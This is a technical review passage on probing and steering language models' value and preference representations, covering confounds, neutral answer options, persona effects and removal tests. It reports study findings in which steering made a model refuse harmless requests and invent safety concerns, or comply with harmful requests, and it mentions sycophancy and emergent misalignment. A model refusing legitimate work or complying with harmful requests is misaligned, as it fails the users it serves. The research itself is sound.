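The paper argues that intrinsic and prompted values also share a mechanism. To isolate it, the researchers applied singular value decomposition to each pair of vectors. This yields a first axis, which they call shared, and a second axis at right angles to it, which captures the difference.

For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1 with a positive cosine $c$, the first axis lies halfway between them:

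$$u = \frac{a + b}{\lVert a + b \rVert}, \qquad \lVert a + b \rVert^2 = 2 + 2c$$

The projection of $a$ onto it is

$$a \cdot u = \frac{1 + c}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

and the same holds for $b$. The axis therefore contains $(1 + c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. For a cosine of 0.3 that is 65 percent. For two unrelated vectors with a cosine of 0.02 it is still 51 percent. The method produces a "shared" axis for any two vectors, so the existence of the axis is no evidence of a common mechanism.

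Another problem arises when the vectors differ in length, because the first axis then lies closer to the longer one. If $b$ is twice as long as $a$ and their cosine is 0.3, the first axis holds 99 percent of $b$'s squared length but only 15 percent of $a$'s. The paper's formula uses the vectors at their original lengths.

An axis that affects two outputs may still combine two variables. In SEPARATE, the difference-in-means vectors for statements and choices point along $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, so their first axis is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This axis contains 99.7 percent of both vectors' squared length. Adding it raises both scores, even though statements depend only on $h_1$ and choices only on $h_2$.

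The researchers offer separate evidence for the shared axes. They reduced the ten axes to two dimensions, which explained 72.5 percent of the variance, and the result resembled Schwartz's circle. It matched his four broad groups of values well ($R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7) and the ten individual values better than chance. The difference axes did not reproduce the circle. Accidental overlap between vectors is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the shared axes probably carry information about values. Kozlowski and Boutyline's study of word meanings suggests, however, that a model could learn which values belong together from text alone.

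The causal evidence comes from individual neurons in the MLP blocks, each of which adds a direction to the residual stream. The researchers kept the neurons whose output lay most strongly in the plane of the two vectors. They classified a neuron as shared if its output pointed within 30 degrees of the shared axis, and used the same limit for neurons unique to the intrinsic or the prompted condition. If the neurons were spread evenly across all directions in the plane, each of the three groups would contain a sixth of them. The shared group was the largest at every threshold the researchers tried.

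In Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying neuron activity by seven raised English questionnaire scores by 1.28 points for the shared neurons, 0.03 for those unique to the intrinsic condition and 0.66 for those unique to the prompted one. The effects were more similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where doubling the activity raised scores by an average of 0.72, 0.47 and 0.64 points, respectively, across five languages. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, all three groups lowered the average score. Shared neurons can therefore affect ratings in the two larger models, but a group may have a larger effect simply because it contains more neurons. Comparing groups of equal size would be more convincing. It is also unclear whether the model ordinarily uses the shared axis, which could be tested by removing it.

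None of this settles whether stated and enacted values share a representation, since intrinsic against prompted is a different contrast:

| | Self-report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No value instruction | rates being in charge | chooses a budget plan |
| Instruction to value power | rates being in charge under the instruction | chooses a budget plan under the instruction |

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares a model's behavior with and without an instruction, which is different from comparing its stated and enacted values. A component could be active both with and without an instruction but affect only self-reports, or it could affect both stated and enacted values but disappear when the model receives an instruction. The vectors came from replies to users' everyday questions, which don't fit neatly into either the stated or the enacted category.

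### What a neutral option does to the gap

The answer format can also change the apparent gap between stated and enacted values before anyone looks at activations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. They based the stated rankings on which of two values each model said it preferred in the abstract, and the enacted rankings on its choices between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In one version of each test the model had to pick a side, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". After excluding neutral answers from the rankings, the researchers computed the rank correlation between stated and enacted values.

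| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and enacted rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither test | varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| For stated values only | higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tests | near zero or negative for many models |

Llama 3.1 405B looks inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on whether the questions about its values include a neutral option. The measured relationship between capability and consistency also depends on the answer format. Across the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, the rank correlation between the two was −0.2 with no neutral options, 0.58 with a neutral option only for stated answers, and −0.04 with neutral options in both tests.

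Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of weak preferences. If a model has no clear preference but is forced to choose, its answer adds noise to the ranking. This is plausible, since models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 percent of the stated comparisons when neutral answers were allowed.

The same high rates make the last row hard to interpret. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model were neutral on 90 percent of them, the whole ranking would depend on the other 12 pairs, an average of 1.5 comparisons per value. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models gave almost only neutral answers. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect only a shortage of decisive choices, so it is poor evidence that models act against their stated values.

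Forced-choice questions can also confound a probe's results. If a model would answer "Depends" if allowed, a slight bias toward the first option may determine its choice. The labels then reflect the order of the options as well as the model's values, and a probe trained on them can learn both. Allowing neutral answers would show which labels are suspect.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt before the dilemmas. The correlation between the stated rankings and the models' choices rose for a few models and fell for many, including consistently among the Claude models. Instructing a model to follow certain values, even its own stated ones, therefore doesn't guarantee that its choices will match them.

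### Ratings that remain in the conversation

When a questionnaire and a task share a conversation, the model can use its own ratings when it makes the later decision. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much this matters in 11 models. They asked about intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, then gave the models the corresponding task. They tested each model in about 54 conditions, varying the system prompt, random seed and temperature (which controls how random the output is). The questionnaire and task shared a conversation in one set-up and took place in separate conversations in the other.

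| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

These are average correlations within models. The effect of the shared session is clearest for sycophancy, where self-reports stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups (0.59) but behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to *context priming*, in which a question about a policy acts as a weak instruction to follow it. For implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers, whether or not the questionnaire was still in the context.

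The models differed widely, which the averages across tasks don't show. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate sessions, while Qwen 235B's dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. The usual, more general personality questions didn't predict behaviour in either set-up.

Giving a model a questionnaire and a decision task in the same conversation can create what looks like a shared representation. Suppose the model rates being in charge at 5 and then chooses a budget plan. Attention can carry the 5 forward, so a direction for "the earlier rating" is active in both tasks and affects the choice. A probe or steering test could find that direction even if the model would have based its choice on something else without the questionnaire.

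Kocielnik and colleagues regard the correlations between self-reports and behaviour that survive in separate sessions as signs of a common cause in the model's stable state, shaped by training. Separate sessions rule out copying from earlier answers. But each correlation is calculated across conditions within one model, whose weights never changed, so something that differed between conditions must have made self-reports and behaviour vary together. That could be the wording of the system prompt, which was the same in matching sessions. Giving the two sessions unrelated system prompts would test this.

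The researchers also replaced the small variations in settings with 30 detailed character descriptions. Self-reports became more consistent between sessions in 75 percent of model-task combinations. But models whose self-reports had not correlated positively with their behaviour when the two were measured in separate sessions still showed no positive correlation.

### Matching controls to confounds

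Each of these problems suggests a control:

| What else differs | How it can look like a value | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Value words and topics | the vector promotes a vocabulary, such as business terms | paraphrases without those words, and the same questions in both groups |
| Option letters and order | choices shift towards A | counterbalanced options, in both building and testing the vector |
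| Rating scale | ratings rise on every item | vectors built from one format and tested on another |
| Length and layout | replies become longer or contain more lists | texts matched for both |
| Instruction to comply | the model goes along with any prompt | a vector from instructions unrelated to values |
| Content of the options | different texts separate, whatever the model prefers | the same texts, grouped by the model's choice |
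| Earlier answers | the choice follows a rating still in the conversation | separate sessions with unrelated system prompts |

Researchers need to counterbalance the answer letters when they build the vector, so that it doesn't encode the difference between A and B. They also need to do so when they test it, or a general shift towards A could count as a shift towards Power. If the power-seeking plan is A in half of the test dilemmas and B in the other half, a push towards A raises the Power score in one half and lowers it in the other.

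A *wording-only contrast* produces a vector from the suspected confound alone. To test the effect of value words, one group of texts might describe a mayor's legal powers and the other the mayor's office building, with no approval or criticism in either. To test the effect of compliance, the system prompt might tell the model to prefer blue chairs. The researcher scales each vector to the same length as the Power vector and uses it to steer the same choices. These vectors serve a similar purpose to control tasks for probes. If the vector for mayoral powers shifts budget decisions by 0.8 points and the Power vector shifts them by 1 point, the wording could explain most of the effect.

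Format-swapped tests are easier to interpret when they succeed. If a vector built from free-text replies also changes choices between lettered options, the effect cannot come from letters or a rating scale in the data used to build the vector. Failure is ambiguous, because a model may use different directions for the same thing in different formats, as it can with function vectors. A Power vector that works only on questionnaires may capture general patterns in how the model answers questionnaires, or a real Power direction that the model uses only there.

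Running the controls one at a time can miss a combination of confounds. A third of a vector's effect might come from value words, a third from compliance and a third from the rating scale, in which case no single control would account for most of it. Testing several confounds together avoids this problem. One study of self-report and behaviour, described later, considers twelve shortcut directions.

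## Changes in a direction's meaning across personas and conversations

A Power vector might pass all of these controls in tests that used only short prompts and the model's default assistant character. The same vector may correspond to something else, or push choices the other way, when the model plays a ruthless negotiator or is forty messages into an argument. Success in one context is therefore weak evidence about another. This matters when comparing stated and enacted values, because a questionnaire and a decision task often put the model in different roles.

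A change of format alone can make a probe fail. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones in plain text, then tested them on similar statements in the model's chat format. At layer 56, a true statement still scored higher than a false one 92 percent of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 the probes did no better than chance.

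Steering vectors are also sensitive to context, and Braun lists prompt changes among their known weaknesses. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences from answers to short questions and used them to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Some preferences, such as second-person narration, came through much more weakly than in the short answers, while "tweet style" came through more strongly. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because one judge rated the short answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

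A score can reverse between contexts even if nothing inside the model changes its meaning. Let the first coordinate of an activation record whether an answer is true, and the second whether it suits the character the model is speaking as. For a truthful assistant the two agree, so true answers sit at $(1, 1)$ and false ones at $(-1, -1)$. A probe with weights $(1, 2)$ gives them scores of 3 and −3. Now have the model play someone who believes the Earth is flat. On that subject the true answer moves to $(1, -1)$ and the false one to $(-1, 1)$, and their scores are

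$$1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-1) = -1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \cdot (-1) + 2 \cdot 1 = 1$$

The probe now ranks the false answer higher, although the first coordinate still separates the two answers correctly. The role might instead move the false answer to the "true" side of the first coordinate. The probe would show a reversal in both cases.

### Factuality scores that reverse during a conversation

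Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They started with yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them compare how the model represents right and wrong answers, regardless of which it would have chosen. They then fitted a regularised logistic regression to 90 percent of the questions to find the factuality direction.

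Their main measure adds up the gap between the two answers over all questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the score along the direction, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall.

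In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the prompt then showed two questions with wrong answers. The margin for new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. An ethics direction, built the same way from ethical questions, also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that they had found a direction for the answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelled by factual accuracy, so that the new direction had to work whether or not it was opposite day.

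The new direction held up in the game but not in two longer conversations. One, taken from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as if it had. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but ended up negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Before the consciousness conversation, for example, denying subjective experience scored as more factual than claiming it, but afterwards it scored as less factual.

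The model's own answers changed in much the same places. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

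The correct answer is debatable for questions about consciousness, where the researchers counted denials as factual, but less so for questions about chakras. The scores and the model's answers reversed on the same topics, so the improved direction may still have depended partly on what the model would say in that conversation. Training on opposite-day conversations removes the influence of that game, but a role the model takes on gradually could affect the score in another way.

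Several variations support the explanation that the margin depends on the role the model is playing. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was speaking for. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back. Science fiction had much less effect, even when the story was about a language model with the same name becoming conscious. Conversations that Gemma generated itself had similar effects to the replayed ones. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, though the smaller model may just be worse at using a long context.

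Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering. They used a different direction, fitted to predict "yes" on factual questions from activations at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely on both the consciousness and the chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. So a vector that works as intended in one long conversation can have the opposite effect in another.

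A few clear reversals are enough to rule out the assumption that a direction has the same effect in every context, but a handful of conversations can't show how common reversals are. This experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction, because that direction came from the answer token itself, after the model would already have chosen its answer.

### Whether role-play changes what a model treats as true

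Sturgeon and colleagues got a different result with historical characters. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that light travels through an invisible ether. They scored the statements on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

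Prompting the model to play the character changed what it said but hardly moved the false beliefs towards "true". The main effect was that scores fell less for falsehoods the character believed than for those the character would have rejected. Training had a wider range of effects. The researchers compared fine-tuning on in-character answers with Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character and on the model's own in-character reflections. They also included *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

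| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them later | Cosine between old and new truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% | 0.82 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.58 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the shift in the last one concerns falsehoods about historical atrocities. The cosines also depend on the setting; the first was about 0.97 in another comparison. Still, the two deeper kinds of training seem to have rotated the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model.

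Prompted role-play reversed factuality scores in Lampinen and colleagues' study but barely moved them in Sturgeon and colleagues'. The studies used different models and conversation lengths, but the difference in their probes may matter most. Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on answers in the assistant's own voice, and only the opposite-day setting separated truth from what the speaker would say. Their direction could therefore still depend on what the speaker would say in other roles. Sturgeon and colleagues trained on plain statements with no speaker. They also found that their truth direction was almost perpendicular (cosine −0.003) to a direction separating what a character believes from what it rejects, much like the two coordinates in the flat-Earth example. They measured statements in the user's turn but report that moving them to the assistant's turn did not change the results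 significantly, so position alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the studies.

A failed transfer also doesn't prove that no stable direction exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of true and false statements. For one set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labelled true statements as lies, because the user expected falsehoods. A probe trained on that set ranked ordinary true statements above false ones only 28 percent of the time. The reversed labels would produce this result even if the model represented truth as usual, so it doesn't establish a reversal inside the model. Probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance on the dishonesty set, but a single probe trained on all the sets worked well on each one.

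Steering along that general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. A researcher who trains a Power probe on many roles at once may therefore find a direction that predicts well across those roles but doesn't control the model's choices in any of them.

Ying and colleagues also propose a better measure of similarity between probes, which weights each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it:

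$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This makes sense because $\cos_\Sigma$ is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.9 for the two regression probes in SEPARATE.

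### A preference vector that follows the persona

The strongest case for a representation that several personas share comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had models choose repeatedly between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and used the choices to estimate how much the model favours each task. In the kind of model they fitted, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, task $i$ has an average utility $\mu_i$ with some spread $\sigma_i$, and the chance of choosing it over task $j$ is

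$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two utilities differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better task 76 percent of the time. The tasks came from five public collections and ranged from ordinary chatbot requests to competition maths and harmful prompts.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a ridge probe to predict each task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They used no persona prompt at this stage, so the utilities were those of the default assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions from layer 32 correlated at 0.825 with the utilities of unseen tasks.

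A probe can predict utilities just by recognising kinds of task, since the assistant likes some kinds and dislikes others. To measure how well this alone predicts them, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which converts a text into a vector. An early write-up used an encoder with only 22 million parameters. A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* objected that the comparison was unfair and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which the paper uses. The probe on Gemma's own activations still predicted utilities better, especially for topics left out of training, and the same held for the larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

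On other tasks, the encoder matched the preference probe at separating true claims from false ones and at distinguishing political positions. When both read the user's message, the encoder was better at separating harmful requests from benign ones. Evidently, much of what looks like evaluation can come from the text.

More telling tests keep the task the same and change the preference. In one, the prompt described the model as hating or adoring cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. In another, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. Of 50 tasks, the matching one showed the largest rise in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that responded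 only to the task would miss these changes, but one that detected praise for the task's subject in the context could catch many of them. Gilg and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context constant.

Their most striking result came from an evil persona who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. The researchers filled in the assistant's reply and read the probe at its end. Harmful items scored below benign ones with the default assistant (a gap of −4.52) but above them with the evil persona (+1.15). The text encoder did not reproduce this reversal, but the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the assistant's turn. At the user's turn, and in Qwen at either turn, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

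Lampinen and colleagues treat a reversal as a warning about a factuality direction, while Gilg and colleagues treat one as support for a preference direction. Both can be right, because whether a reversal counts for or against an interpretation depends on what the direction is supposed to represent. The facts about sound in a vacuum don't depend on who is speaking, so a factuality score should not change with the role. Preferences differ between characters, so a preference score should change. A researcher should therefore decide what the direction is supposed to represent before looking at the scores. This is harder for Power, because the direction could represent how much the current character wants power, which should change with the persona, or whether a plan gives someone control, which should not.

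### Prediction and steering under other personas

Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for the assistant and six prompted personas, including an evil persona, a mathematician and a slacker. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. When the assistant probe was applied without retraining to activations from the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's own utilities at 0.243.

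If the probe had still predicted the assistant's preferences as accurately as before, its correlation with the evil persona's utilities should have been about $0.825 \times (-0.146) = -0.12$. The actual correlation was 0.243, which shows that the persona changed the probe's scores in the right direction. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona, the probe's scores correlated more strongly with the second persona's utilities than the first persona's utilities did. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

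The transferred scores were also strongly biased towards the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on. In the 30 pairings that leave out the assistant, predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with that persona's preferences and at 0.43 with those of the persona being tested. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised average transfer to a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

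The probes for the seven personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues correctly reply that probes with very different weights can give similar scores. But the similar scores could come from two correlated variables, as in SEPARATE.

Steering gives stronger evidence. At layer 23 of Gemma, the researchers added the assistant's preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Varying the steering strength moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, with the largest change only 6 percent of the typical length of an activation. The same vector controlled choices under every prompted persona, including choices between two harmful tasks. Steering only one task's tokens had about half the effect.

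The early write-up had reported only a "weak but statistically significant" steering effect. The later success depended partly on choosing the right layers, since the effect was strong only between layers 17 and 26. A researcher who tested the wrong layer could easily have concluded that the direction has no control. Gilg and colleagues call the range of steering strengths exploratory because they added the largest one after seeing results, but this hardly weakens the finding, given the size of the effect.

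### Does the vector track compliance with the persona?

Some of these results could occur if the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely and did not represent preference. Gilg and colleagues give six arguments against this explanation.

The best evidence against the compliance explanation comes from steering. The evil persona chose whichever task was steered positively, including helpful tasks that it is prompted to despise. If the vector increased compliance with the prompt, adding it to any task should have pushed the persona towards harm. The vector could also make the default assistant, which has no persona prompt, choose a harmful task.

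The researchers also varied where the persona came from. When they moved the evil prompt to an earlier message, steering both tasks still moved the probability of choosing one of them from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the choice shared a message. They also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a character trained into the weights. Without a persona prompt, a probe from the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. The researchers chose the best of several layers for each character, so the probe's advantage is probably somewhat inflated.

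The fourth argument is that the probe tracks the model's choices even when a prompt gives conflicting preferences, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious. The prompt doesn't specify which preference takes priority, so the researchers conclude that the probe measures how the model itself resolves the conflict. This is less convincing, because a measure of how well a task fits the whole prompt would also have to balance the two. The fifth is that the researchers trained the probe without a persona prompt. This makes a compliance direction less likely but, as they admit, doesn't rule out one that happens to correlate with the assistant's preferences.

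Finally, strong steering in either direction made the default assistant uncooperative in open-ended conversation. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while positive steering sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it. If the vector simply controlled compliance, steering in one of the two directions should have made the assistant more cooperative.

Together these arguments make simple compliance with a persona prompt unlikely. They don't rule out that the vector makes a task more salient, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. A "pick this one" signal added to a task's tokens would control the choice under any persona, whether or not the task is harmful. Researchers could test this by adding the vector to one of two items and asking the model which is longer or which comes first in the alphabet. If the model then picks the steered item, the vector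 does more than represent a preference.

### Effects beyond choice

The preference vector affects whether Gemma complies with requests, as well as which task it chooses. Steering in the positive direction at layer 25 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent. Steering equally strongly in the negative direction lowered compliance with benign requests from 100 to 70 percent, and with sensitive ones to 35 percent.

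Steering along the direction also affected ethical judgement in long documents. In one scenario, a finance chief writes to a friend about an unannounced takeover. When given a harmless version of the document, the model never raised an ethical problem without steering. It raised one 49 percent of the time when the researchers steered negatively on the corresponding passage, and 2 percent of the time when they steered on an unrelated passage of similar length. The probe also separated true claims from false ones without any steering, and telling the model to be a compulsive liar reversed the order. Because the direction is related to truth, refusal and ethics, it resembles the valence-assent axis at least as much as a representation of task preferences.

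Some of these effects depended on the active persona. On questions that invited self-reflection, a positive push raised the evil persona's rated evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, but the default assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. Someone who tested the vector only on the assistant would conclude that it has no effect on cruelty. At the same steering strength, the evil persona complied with 95 percent of harmful requests and the assistant with 45 percent.

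### Limits of the sharing

Transfer nearly vanished when the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, to be a sadist. Probes worked well on the data they were trained for, with correlations of 0.94 for the default assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the assistant probe's correlation was −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist probe's was 0.05 on the assistant. Fine-tuning may have installed a partly separate set of preferences, which would fit the rotated truth directions that Sturgeon and colleagues found after deeper training. However, transfer did occur with the characters trained into Llama 8B, so training alone can't explain the result. The size of the model or how extreme the character is may also matter.

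Steering also failed on Qwen. Qwen's probe predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's, but the largest change in choice probability across six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to forty times more strongly did not help. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken the effect of steering at a single layer. So far, the evidence that one vector controls the choices of many personas comes from one model.

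Even in Gemma, more than one direction can predict utilities. Gilg and colleagues removed the original direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new, perpendicular probes predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on new ones. The second direction tracked the preferences of prompted personas about as well as the first (median correlation 0.55 versus 0.58). The researchers therefore claim that a direction with these properties exists, but explicitly don't claim that it is unique.

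They also removed the original preference vector while Gemma was choosing. Its choices matched its unmodified choices 98 to 99 percent of the time, even at layer 23, where steering was most effective. Removing random directions as a control unexpectedly changed more choices, with agreement as low as 75 percent. This may be because a random direction overlaps with a few coordinates where activations are very large, while a probe's direction has little overlap with them. In terms of the four claims, the vector is decodable and steerable, but this test gives no evidence that ordinary choices depend on it. The information may also exist elsewhere, so removing several directions together would be a fairer test.

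An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas". The current abstract says more cautiously that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas tested, which fits these results better.

### Persona as a confound in comparing statements with choices

A value vector can pick up persona differences from the examples used to build it. Suppose the Power examples come from a model told to be a ruthless executive and the others from the default assistant. The difference in means will contain whatever distinguishes the executive from the assistant, including tone and willingness to break rules. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the main dimension along which a model's personas differ tracks how much the model is operating in its default assistant mode.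 A vector built from the executive examples probably includes a component along that dimension, so steering with it might raise Power scores just by making the model answer less like an assistant.

A better contrast would use two executives who differ only in their interest in power. The researcher could also remove the assistant dimension from the vector and check what effect is left. It is also worth repeating the extraction under several personas, as the ICML 2026 paper *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* did for traits such as assertiveness. The paper found that the vectors depended materially on the persona, and that differences between them corresponded to differences in how well they worked as probes and in their steering effects.

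Comparisons of stated and enacted values often change the persona along with the task. A questionnaire item such as "It is important to me to be in charge" addresses the assistant, while a budget task may cast the model as a business partner. If a probe trained on the questionnaire fails on the budget task, the model may use separate variables for statements and decisions, or it may use a different variable for each persona, with each variable covering both statements and decisions.

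Gilg and colleagues vary the persona, but they train, test and steer on choices alone. In a few illustrative conversations, steering also changed the model's stated willingness to do a task, from 0 to 12 out of 10, but they never compare what a persona says it values with what it chooses. Their results support some sharing of representations between different personas' choices in Gemma. Comparing statements with choices would require having the same persona answer a questionnaire and make the decisions, then repeating this for at least one persona whose preferences differ sharply from the assistant's.

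## Testing self-report and behaviour under the same intervention

A questionnaire and a decision task differ in wording, format and often persona, so a gap between their results has many possible causes. Adding the same vector to the activations in both contexts removes one source of difference. If a Power vector raises a model's rating of being in charge but leaves its budget decisions unchanged, the same intervention has affected self-report and behaviour differently.

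Selective movement like this is more informative than joint movement. In the toy model, the difference-in-means vector moves both scores in either version, but only in SHARED does $(1, 0)$ move choices. A vector that moves statements alone is therefore evidence against SHARED, as long as some other vector moves the choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues built their study of risk-taking around this comparison. At each steered layer they added

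$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sigma v$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations' projections onto $v$. A dose of $\alpha = 1$ therefore moves the score along $v$ by one standard deviation. Because $\sigma$ can differ between a questionnaire and a task, the dose is the same relative to ordinary variation, but the added vector may be longer in one context than in the other. The researchers ran each model with $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ and called the difference between the two outputs the *swing*.

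### Removing directions from the vector or from the model

A vector that moves both channels may do so through a component that has nothing to do with the trait. To find out what an effect depends on, a researcher can remove a whole set of directions. The first step is to turn them into perpendicular vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ of length 1 that span the same space, because otherwise the subtraction would count any overlap between them more than once. Then

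$$x \leftarrow x - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (x \cdot q_i)\, q_i$$

If $x$ is the steering vector, the test shows whether the effect depends on what the vector shares with the removed directions. If $x$ is the hidden state (the model's own activation) at every layer and token position, the test shows whether the effect depends on those directions anywhere between the injection and the answer. For example, a Power vector might work by causing a later layer to compute "answer with a high number". Removing the high-number direction from the vector would then leave the effect intact, while removing it from the hidden states would eliminate the effect.

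Researchers developed removal tests because probes can't show whether a model uses the property they detect, a limitation Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed deleting the property and measuring how this affects the model's performance on its task. They worked with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed its directions, and repeated this with new probes until none did clearly better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

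Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of this work with two other removal methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE, a more elaborate method, provably removes all linear information about the property. In these tests, unmodified BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it scored about 94 percent.

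| Property removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | repeated probes | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| End of a phrase | repeated probes | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical role | repeated probes, re-run | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
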